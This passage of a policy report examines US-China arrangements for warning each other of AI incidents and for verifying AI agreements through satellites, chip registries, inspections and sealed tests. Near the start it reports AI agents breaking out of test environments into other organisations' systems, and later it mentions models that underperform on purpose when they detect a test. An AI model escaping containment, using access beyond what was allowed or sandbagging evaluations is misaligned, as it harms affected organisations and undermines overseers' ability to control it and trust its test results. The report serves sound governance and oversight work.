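If a Chinese company's AI agent damaged hospitals in Munich and Chicago, Beijing might hear even less. China's reporting measures mainly cover operators whose own networks or services suffer an incident, so a company whose agent caused damage only abroad could argue that it had nothing to report. China has a broader basis for action in its 2025 national emergency plan, which, as Karson and Koh note, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But Beijing would still have to tell companies that harm to foreigners counts as a reportable incident.

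### Should the 2026 agent incidents have triggered an alert?

Several American AI agents left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems in 2026, before the two presidents agreed on a channel. OpenAI disclosed that a model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records, according to EconoTimes. The attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and the escapes that Anthropic disclosed were similar.

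These incidents probably didn't qualify for an urgent alert under the strict IAPS definition, because they didn't require a large-scale emergency response. SB 53 might not have led to a report either, because there were no known injuries. A channel that only forwarded reports required by law could have missed the clearest real examples of the problem it is meant to handle.

The observable triggers are a better guide. An urgent alert was justified if OpenAI, on discovering the Hugging Face attacks, could not confirm that every agent had stopped, because nobody could have known then that the damage would stay small. If the company had already stopped them all, a routine notice within a few days would have been enough. In the Australian case, Australia should have heard first, and China could have received a short account later so that its laboratories could check their own test environments.

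Each side should report any incident it would want to hear about if it had happened on the other side. Some American officials would object to telling Beijing about an accident that caused almost no harm. But if an agent from a Chinese laboratory had broken out of a test and entered an allied government's computers, Washington would want to know, even if the agent did almost no harm.

### False alarms and silence

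A low reporting threshold would produce many false alarms. Suppose that monitoring systems at American laboratories flag 500 suspicious events a year, of which only two deserve an alert. If Washington forwarded them all, 99.6% would be false alarms and Beijing would soon stop reading them. Suppose instead that an engineer first checked whether each event had affected outside computers, and that this check removed 98% of the false alarms. Washington would then send about twelve alerts a year, two of them real, and a duty officer could reasonably take each one seriously.

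If the engineer cannot rule out an incident within 30 minutes, the government should send the alert marked "unconfirmed" and correct it later. Neither side should punish an honest mistake, and neither should put its forces on higher readiness because of an AI alert alone.

The greater danger is that a company or government may stay silent about an incident, hoping to fix the problem before anyone notices. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for more than two days, and acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Foreign hospitals and banks could detect an AI accident in the same way, though they might take much longer to identify the cause.

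The best remedy is to make the first message easy to send. It should include no admission of fault, and the receiver should promise not to publish it without consent. Regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that call promptly, which would give the companies' lawyers less reason to delay. Chinese and American experts could meet every six months to review incidents that had since become public and ask why some had produced no alert.

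## Checking that commitments are kept

A government can tell from outside roughly how many very large AI data centres another country has, but not yet what the computers inside them are doing, at least not well enough to satisfy a suspicious rival. Verification, which means checking without relying on trust, is therefore much easier for promises about how many of these centres a country has than for promises about how it uses them.

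An incident channel can work on good faith for a while, because a country that sends honest warnings loses little if the other stays silent. A limit on development requires more trust. In the invented example of two countries deciding whether to race, each had to be 50% confident that the other would hold back before restraint made sense, and good inspections lowered that figure. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing frontier AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

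### What outsiders can see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These sites can be recognised by their cooling towers, which are unusual on a fairly small building. Smaller sites are harder to detect, because 1,000 chips can be cooled with the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

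The 10-megawatt figure is based on one piece of open research, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that tried to hide a data centre could probably conceal one larger than 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records help to find large, steady users but do not show what the power is for, since a climate simulation runs day and night just as AI training does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that nobody has published an estimate of how often power readings would lead inspectors to mistake other computing for AI training.

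Chip sales are easier to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had located the buildings housing only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

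Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on how long it would need to break the agreed limit. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, and each chip delivers 4×10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum. Then 100,000 chips deliver 4×10^19 operations per second. Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same sum for other sizes gives:

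| Size of training run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10^25 operations | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10^24 operations | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

A satellite would probably miss a site with 1,000 chips, but that site would need eight years to reach 10^26 operations, and its model would be out of date long before then. A government could therefore check a limit of 10^26 largely from outside, unless its rival was very good at hiding things. It could not check a limit of 10^24 this way, because the same small site would exceed it within a month.

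Verifiers need some form of access to check which model a company is training, how the model scored on a safety test or how it behaves, because satellites cannot show any of these things.

### Matching the check to the promise

The more access an agreement requires, the harder it is to sign, so negotiators should ask for the least intrusive check that would show whether commitments are being kept.

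| Commitment | Least intrusive check that would suffice | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of incidents | Compare the alerts with incidents that later become public | None |
| Exchange testing methods | Both sides test the same open-weight model | None |
| Be able to stop all copies of a model within 15 minutes | An observer watches an unannounced drill | A short visit |
| Release no model that helps people make biological weapons | A sealed test on neutral hardware | The model, in a form nobody can copy |
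| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Sealed records of which model ran on which computers | A sample of the records |
| Stay below a limit on training | Satellites and a chip registry, plus workload records if the limit is low | Large sites and some records |
| Do no research towards superintelligence | Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear decisions | National intelligence | None that either military would grant |

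To check the waiting period, for example, an inspector would only have to learn that the company's researchers were still using the old model, without learning anything about the new model's design. Amodo lists almost the same claim among those its tools could help check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the checking of large-scale computing into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a country used its declared chips as it said it did, and that it made no undeclared use of others, whether at a known site or a hidden one. The paper describes six "layers" of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap a data centre's network, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle expose a violation without the others, so a country would have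 to defeat all six to cheat undetected. In practice the three technical layers are not fully independent, because a state that controls the building may be able to interfere with all three.

Two other studies are more hopeful about what is possible soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concedes that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but says that physical access, such as visits to data centres, can often take their place. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial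 progress. These findings are compatible, because an agreement could start fairly soon if it let inspectors into buildings, but not if it relied on devices alone.

| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | In use | Low for a country that already has satellites | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Chip registry | Could start soon for new chips | Mostly paperwork; under $1 million over several years for location checks | Chips already sold |
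| Inspections | Ready once governments consent | Staff and travel; no published estimate | Nobody is watching between visits |
| Workload records and reruns | Small pilots | A secure cluster for the reruns | A rerun may not match the original exactly |
| Devices on networks | A design, not yet tested in hardware | A few engineers for a few months, for a demonstration | A second, hidden connection |
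| Power sensors | Laboratory tests | No published estimate | Unknown rate of false alarms |
| Devices inside chips | Five and a half to eight years from wide use | New chip designs and gradual replacement of old chips | The buyer has to trust the manufacturer |
| Sealed evaluations | Demonstrated between willing partners | No published estimate | A model may behave differently in a test |
| Whistleblowers | Could start now | Low | Fear and loyalty |
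| National intelligence | In use | Secret | Governments can rarely show their evidence |

### Chip registries and inspections

A registry records who owns each chip and where it is. The manufacturer gives the chip an identity number and reports who bought it. The owner then reports the chip's location and any later sale, move or scrapping. Inspectors compare these reports with what they find on site.

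A chip registry is practical because few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The registry would be much weaker if China left out chips from its own factories, so Beijing would have to open its production records.

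Software could confirm a chip's rough location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would confirm which country a chip is in in many cases, but not which building.

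Inspectors at a site do not have to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips are doing forbidden work and inspectors pick 300 at random, the probability that they miss all of the forbidden work is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips involved. That chance is almost the same whatever the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 chips, however, 1% is 1,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^24 operations in a month. If only 100 chips there were doing forbidden work, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

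The result depends on a reliable check. If the check detects forbidden work only half the time, the probability of catching the site falls to 78%. False alarms are just as much of a problem. If the check wrongly flags one in a thousand chips doing permitted work, inspectors have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm at a compliant site. The agreement should require a second, independent test before anyone makes an accusation.

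Inspectors also have to choose the chips themselves, and the operator must not have time to change what the chips are doing. A government might have its own reasons for refusing a visit, but Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a breach of the procedure, since otherwise a country with something to hide would refuse.

### Records of workloads

An inspection shows what a chip is doing today. To check last month's work, inspectors need records that the operator cannot rewrite, and one way to get them is as follows:

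1. The operator records each job and sends the inspectors a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The hash does not reveal what the record contains.
2. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random.
3. The operator sends the matching records to a small cluster that both sides guard.
4. The cluster repeats the jobs and reports only whether the results agree.

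*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a version in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. It would work with existing chips and mostly ordinary parts, but would need guards and access controls.

Running the same job twice can give slightly different results, because a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order may round them differently. The checking program has to tolerate these small differences without missing real cheating. At a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem, according to the meeting's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

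A mathematical alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove they did a computation correctly without revealing the data. These proofs have usually taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation. Special hardware could speed them up, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that only three of the hardware designs it surveyed had a reported trial on a machine-learning model. All three trials used convolutional networks, which are much smaller than today's large language models.

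### Devices on networks and chips

A company that secretly trained a model in a monitored data centre would eventually want to get the model out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. It hashes everything that passes, and inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later demand the data behind a random sample. By the same arithmetic as for chips, 3,200 samples would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreported 0.1% of the records.

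Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaking. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device in hardware. Like any monitor placed where data leaves a building, it works only if guards make sure that data cannot leave another way.

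Power sensors give only a rough picture of activity, which makes them less likely to leak a company's methods but also less useful for checking. Ansari reports that programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power and network use, but only where the operator was cooperating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, comes closer to the more relevant case of an operator who lies. It uses measurements from an H200 chip that include training hidden inside work declared as serving users. These laboratory measurements are still far from the conditions in a hall of 100,000 chips.

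Meters inside the chips would give the most detail. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres. If work began in January 2027, a treaty could not rely on these meters until some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

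A field trial in Europe may show which of these methods survive an attack. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes fitting monitoring equipment to 16 H100 chips that do real work at a government-funded research institute. The trial will check where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is running. Over 18 months, an independent team at the institute will try to fool the equipment, following a plan that Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be made public even if they are bad. Lucid says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10%, which would be accurate enough to spot a large secret run but could miss 10,000 chips at a site with 100,000.

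### Testing a model without handing it over

Checking a commitment about what a model can do requires testing the model. The United States would not send its strongest model to Beijing, and China would not send its test questions on biological weapons to Washington. They could instead use a sealed computer in a neutral place. First they would agree on the testing program and inspect its code. One side would then load its model, and the other would load its questions. The program would output only the agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", and staff from both countries would watch technicians wipe the machine.

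OpenMined, a non-profit, has run a small demonstration of this idea with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. According to Lawfare, the partners inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. However, the partners were friendly, and none had the resources or motives of a hostile state.

A good score in a sealed test does not guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. China's TC260 has already described models that deliberately do worse when they detect a test. The developer could also submit one model for testing and release another. This second problem looks easier to solve. Participants at the May workshop thought current methods could probably prove which version of a model is running, and Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype. This would also help companies detect whether an intruder had tampered with a model.

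### Whistleblowers and national intelligence

Large secret projects need staff, any of whom might talk. A whistleblower programme would list the violations that staff may report, give them a private route to the inspectors and protect them from punishment. If 200 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the inspectors would have an 87% chance of hearing about it. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%.

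The weak point in relying on whistleblowers is the assumption that employees decide independently whether to report violations. If they all fear prison, perhaps none will. A Chinese engineer who described a laboratory's work to foreigners could be charged with espionage, and an American with a security clearance would take a similar risk. Both governments would have to change their laws before a whistleblowing programme could be of much use. Baker and colleagues count such programmes among the simplest methods to set up but call their effectiveness unclear. Interviews are also unreliable, because inspectors cannot be sure when someone is lying.

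Intelligence agencies already intercept messages, recruit sources and study satellite pictures, and they need no agreement to do so. But a government that finds a violation this way may be unable to prove it without exposing the source, and the other side can deny it. A promise not to obstruct monitoring would help. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Washington and Beijing could make the same promise about large AI data centres without admitting inspectors.

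### Why limits on computing power weaken

As training methods improve, a fixed limit on training compute becomes too high, perhaps within a few years. If the computation needed for a certain dangerous ability halves each year, it falls tenfold in about 3.3 years. A model that takes 10^26 operations in December 2026 would then take 10^25 by spring 2030 and 10^24 by summer 2033. By that summer, 1,000 chips could train it in a month, in a building that no satellite would pick out.

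Lowering the limit to keep pace brings more and smaller sites under the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they expect the search for hidden sites to reach that point first. According to their comparison of proposals, the draft treaty against superintelligence by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) sets its monitoring threshold at just 16 H100 chips, the size of Lucid's whole trial. Enforcing a threshold that low would require a registry of individual chips. This is a good reason to start a registry early, since each year without one adds more unrecorded chips.

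Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. Ansari cites research finding that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically uses less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. A small model can learn from the answers of a large one. Groups on different continents have jointly trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with frontier models.

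A larger share of computation now happens after training. A developer might train a model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and then let it work a hundred times longer on each hard problem. The extra time could let the model solve problems it would otherwise fail, but it would not change the training figure. Training is also becoming more like ordinary use, which will make it harder for an inspector to confirm that a site is not training models. In one common method, a model produces many answers and learns from the best of them, and much of the training run is spent generating those answers, as in ordinary use.

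Limits on compute are still useful for deciding which models must be tested. Governments could require developers to have a model tested if its training run exceeds 10^26 operations, and use separate rules to cover dangerous abilities in smaller models. They could also limit how many chips may run a single model, which is easier to check because heavy use still takes a large site. But a criminal needs hardly any chips to ask a model a few dangerous questions, so counting chips would not reveal this misuse.

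Rules on research are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to do so and warns that work on verification could also show people how to evade the rules.

### Secrets and spying

The main objection to inspection is that it lets a rival see inside a country's most valuable laboratories. An inspector could learn how a company arranges its chips, what it is training and where its security is weak. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. When this became public, it helped end the inspection mission.

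Another worry is that a meter inside a chip that can report to a foreign government might also be able to switch the chip off. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips; Nvidia said the chips had no back doors. Ansari expects many countries to reject remote shutdown because it would give the few states that produce chips so much power over the rest.

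The best technical way to protect secrets is to limit what the checks reveal. Governments can use hashes, sealed computers and coarse sensors to settle an agreed question without exposing much else. The article in Lawfare points out that both parties can inspect every byte of a program, but can't examine a human inspector that thoroughly. However, each government will suspect hardware that the other has built. Open designs and splitters that let the host see every message reduce this problem but don't remove it.

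The United States, China and every EU member state already accept inspections of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Its "managed access" rules let the host cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during the most intrusive inspections, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. An AI agreement could copy these rules. It could also exempt small sites, as Baker and colleagues propose, and require several parties to approve any action against a violator, so that no single government could use the monitoring system to shut down AI systems on its own.

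These replies are fairly convincing for a commercial data centre whose owner has declared it, but much weaker for military sites. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that detailed rules on mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles, and better hardware will not persuade a navy to let a rival examine its drones.

American and Chinese specialists have at least begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, sorts the methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and asks how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. The paper cautions that the methods vary in maturity and that officials and companies still need to test them. The people who would have to accept the equipment should also help build it.

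### What the EU could host or run

The EU could run some checks without waiting for the United States or China. The Commission can already require access to models on the European market, so it could test whether a company's published results are correct. Member states could register the chips in European data centres, and the Dutch government's export records could help trace ASML's chipmaking machines. The EU also has experience of inspection under the Euratom treaty. Its inspectors have checked civil nuclear material in member states for more than sixty years, and they now work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency.

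Hosting a neutral test centre would be more delicate for the EU. China may not regard the EU as neutral, since most of its members are American allies, and companies would worry that the AI Office might use what it learned to fine them. A research institute outside the Commission would be a better host. American and Chinese guards would jointly control each entrance, and a written rule would bar regulators from seeing the results without consent.

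The centre could begin by testing equipment instead of real models. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments, two years before the treaty limiting such tests came into force. A European institute could invite an American and a Chinese team to spend a few months trying to fool the same network device or power sensor on a small cluster. If either team succeeded, the governments would learn of the flaw before a treaty depended on the device.

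## Keeping the talks going through disputes over chips, trade and Taiwan

Disputes that have little to do with AI safety can end talks on AI. China has cut official channels with the United States twice since 2022, both times over Taiwan. In November 2026, the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the two presidents met. The US–China dialogue on AI has survived these disputes so far, though there is no public sign of the session promised for November.

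### Chips in exchange for safety

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. The clearest case in the AI talks is a bargain that Singer calls "chips for safety". The United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips, and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. Beijing does not seem to have published an offer in these terms, but its delegates pressed for an end to the controls in Geneva in 2024, and Xi asked for looser ones in September. The bargain makes sense for Washington only if four things are true:

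1. China wants American chips enough to pay for them with safety commitments.
2. China would not make those commitments anyway.
3. The United States could tell whether China was keeping them.
4. The commitments would reduce the danger by more than the extra chips increased it.

The first is less certain than it sounds. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but very few had arrived by July, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Beijing was therefore refusing as many as 750,000 chips that it could have had without promising anything. It may have been protecting its own chip makers, or holding out for newer chips and the machines that make them.

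The second is doubtful for modest commitments. Chinese laboratories already test for extreme risks, and a government that fears losing control of AI has its own reasons to continue. If Washington offered something in return for such work, Beijing would have a reason to hold back the next safety measure until it got another offer. The third depends on what is promised, since testing methods are fairly easy to compare but a limit on training is hard to check.

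The fourth is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody can recall the chips if a government suddenly drops its promise. One company's allowance of 75,000 chips could complete a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 39 days, at the working speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100.

Singer opposes the bargain. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) opposes any agreement that weakens controls on chips or chip-making equipment. He cites an estimate that China's AI industry could have enough computing power in two to three years. That estimate could also support making a deal early, before easing the controls becomes worthless as a concession.

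Washington should refuse to trade computing power for incident warnings and exchanges of testing methods, which benefit China as much as the United States. But China would want something in return for a mutual limit on development. If Washington ever did offer computing power for such a limit, it should let Chinese companies rent it in monitored data centres abroad, so that it could cut off the service after a breach. The new American rules from November restrict this kind of renting.

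Goldstein and Salib would use linkage the other way round, by threatening to throttle trade unless China agrees to slow AI development together with the United States. But China can make threats too. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, and its export controls on minerals helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Threatening to restrict trade could easily end the talks instead of helping them.

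### Why Chinese critics call the talks one-sided

Chinese critics complain that Washington wants China to accept shared safety rules while the United States keeps tightening the controls that hold Chinese developers back. Chen Xia, the Shandong columnist, predicted before the September summit that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on technology, Asia Times reported. The September texts on AI contained no concessions to China on chips.

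The critics also doubt Washington's motives. American officials cited national security to justify the chip controls, and they could cite AI safety to justify new restrictions. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. In July Xi called for human control of AI but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

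The complaint is a strong objection to a joint slowdown that left the chip controls in place but a weak one to an incident channel, because both governments would have the same duties. China also restricts technology for security reasons. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

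### Four disputes in late 2026

The first dispute was over distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. In July American officials threatened to sanction Chinese companies for doing this to American models, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026). On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling American models, and said the Chinese government "likely" knew (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

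The Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on it (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). But the Foreign Ministry called for more cooperation on AI that same day, and the dialogue held its first session on 20 September. The accusation could still do damage later, because an incident channel would have to cover models from these four companies, and their lawyers may not want to report anything that could reach the FBI.

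The new chip rule came on 16 November, as Trump set off for China. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, because Washington thinks buyers there might pass the chips on to China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips.

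The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Bessent's department, which leads the talks on AI safety, therefore also helps draft the controls that China resents. This may help Washington coordinate the two, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that the talks and the controls are part of the same policy.

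China's Foreign Ministry said the rule went against the two countries' "common understandings", according to PTI's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). The presidents still met on 19 November, and Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks. The phrase "minimum guardrails", reported from that meeting, was Trump's. He told NBC that both leaders thought the guardrails were a good idea but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance.

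Five days later, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium and other critical minerals to the United States. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the newspaper that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. The chip rule may be why the AI dialogue's November session did not take place, but no public evidence links the two.

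The trade truce has helped the AI talks so far because it keeps Bessent and He Lifeng meeting. It was due to expire on 10 November, but both governments extended it after a video call four days earlier (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported that Washington agreed to wait until 10 January 2027 before applying its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The US Trade Representative also expects to finish an investigation by the end of the year that could bring new tariffs on Chinese goods. If the truce breaks down in January, the AI dialogue may stop too.

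The dispute over Taiwan has not yet disrupted the AI talks, but it is the one most likely to stop them. In Shenzhen Xi urged the United States to "avoid major disruptions" over the island, and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to the Chinese readout published by Xinhua. Harding wrote in September that a White House review was holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, and that Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". If Trump approves the package, China will have the same grievance that led it to halt arms-control talks in 2024. If he delays it to protect his relationship with Xi, Taiwan will be worse off. Harding wants Washington to base arms sales only on Taiwan's needs and US law, and the AI dialogue has achieved too little to justify doing otherwise.

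### The suspensions of 2022 and 2024

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five civilian fields, including climate change and illegal drugs. On 17 July 2024 it halted consultations on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries had held those consultations only once, in November 2023.

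| Channel | China cut it | The two sides met or spoke again | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | August 2022 | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Defence policy talks | August 2022 | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | August 2022 | January 2024 | Almost 18 months |
| Maritime safety meetings | August 2022 | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Talks between regional commanders | August 2022 | September 2024 | 25 months |
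| Arms-control consultations | July 2024 | Not before Biden left office in January 2025 | At least 6 months |

Washington has also put off talks in anger. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese balloon had flown over the United States, and he did not go until June.

Some channels survived both suspensions. Three weeks after the cuts of August 2022, Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. China needed the agreement because those companies might otherwise have had to leave American stock exchanges. It had less to lose from suspending work on climate change and fentanyl, which Washington wanted badly. If this pattern holds, Beijing will be more likely to suspend the AI dialogue when it thinks the Americans are the ones who mainly want it.

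After formal nuclear talks halted in July 2024, a joint working group on drugs met within two weeks, and one on finance met in August. In September China gave the United States some advance notice that it would test an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. In November Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Governments can therefore give warnings, and even reach short agreements, while formal talks on the same subject are suspended.

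### Opposition at home

Many China hawks in Washington see talks as a trap. Harding doubts that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify would restrain China, and he defines stability as "the absence of coercive Chinese behavior", whether or not the presidents keep meeting. The hawks gained influence in November, after the Republicans lost the midterm elections and a scandal briefly forced Jensen Huang out as Nvidia's chief executive. Congress is considering several bills to limit chip sales, and passing one might prevent a president from offering China looser controls. The administration is also divided. Bessent challenged the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the White House Situation Room this autumn, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

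Chinese officials also face suspicion at home, but some prominent figures support the talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Xi also wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, where he is likely to secure a fourth term, but that incentive could weaken afterwards.

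The dialogue depends heavily on the relationship between the two presidents. Ng reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Geneva talks lapsed when the previous administration left, so officials should write down who runs the dialogue and how it works while the people who set it up are still in office.

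The European Parliament could be the main obstacle in Europe to a formal agreement with China. The EU and China concluded an investment agreement in December 2020. Three months later China imposed sanctions on several members of the Parliament in a dispute over human rights in Xinjiang, and in May 2021 the Parliament froze its approval of the agreement. The Commission can hold a dialogue on AI without a vote, but a treaty with China would probably need the Parliament's consent, and the Parliament could freeze that too.

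### What protects a dialogue

| Measure | Evidence that it helps | Evidence of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Both governments extended the trade truce before it expired | The AI dialogue had a month but no day, and no session became public |
| Civilian hosts | Climate talks resumed after 3 months, military talks after 17 to 25 | Cooperation against drugs, also largely civilian, stopped for almost 18 months |
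| Narrow scope | The audit agreement of 2022 and the missile notice of 2024 | The maritime safety meetings had a narrow subject but stopped for 20 months |
| Technical working groups | Groups on drugs and finance met soon after the halt of July 2024 | No known group on AI exists, so nobody has tested the idea there |
| Third-party hosts | Trade talks in Geneva in May 2025 led both sides to cut tariffs of over 100% | The AI talks of 2024 also took place in Geneva |

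A deadline works best when missing it has consequences. Tariffs could have gone up if the truce had lapsed in November, but nothing happens if officials miss an AI session. The two governments could create a small consequence by promising to announce a new date within two weeks of any postponement.

Another advantage of civilian hosts is that Beijing has been slower to break off economic contacts than military ones. Economic officials already handle the AI talks, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported of the September session. But bargaining is also these officials' job, and Thorbecke wants the AI talks insulated from the economic contest because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". A technical working group with its own calendar would help insulate the talks, because its members could meet even if the ministers cancelled, provided both governments had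 agreed to this beforehand.

A narrow scope protects talks best from other disputes, but only if Beijing also wants the result. China wanted the audit agreement, which may explain why it signed during a crisis. The maritime meetings were just as narrow, but Beijing suspected that they mainly helped American ships operate near its coast. Warnings about runaway AI agents should be more like the audit agreement, because Chinese hospitals and banks need them too.

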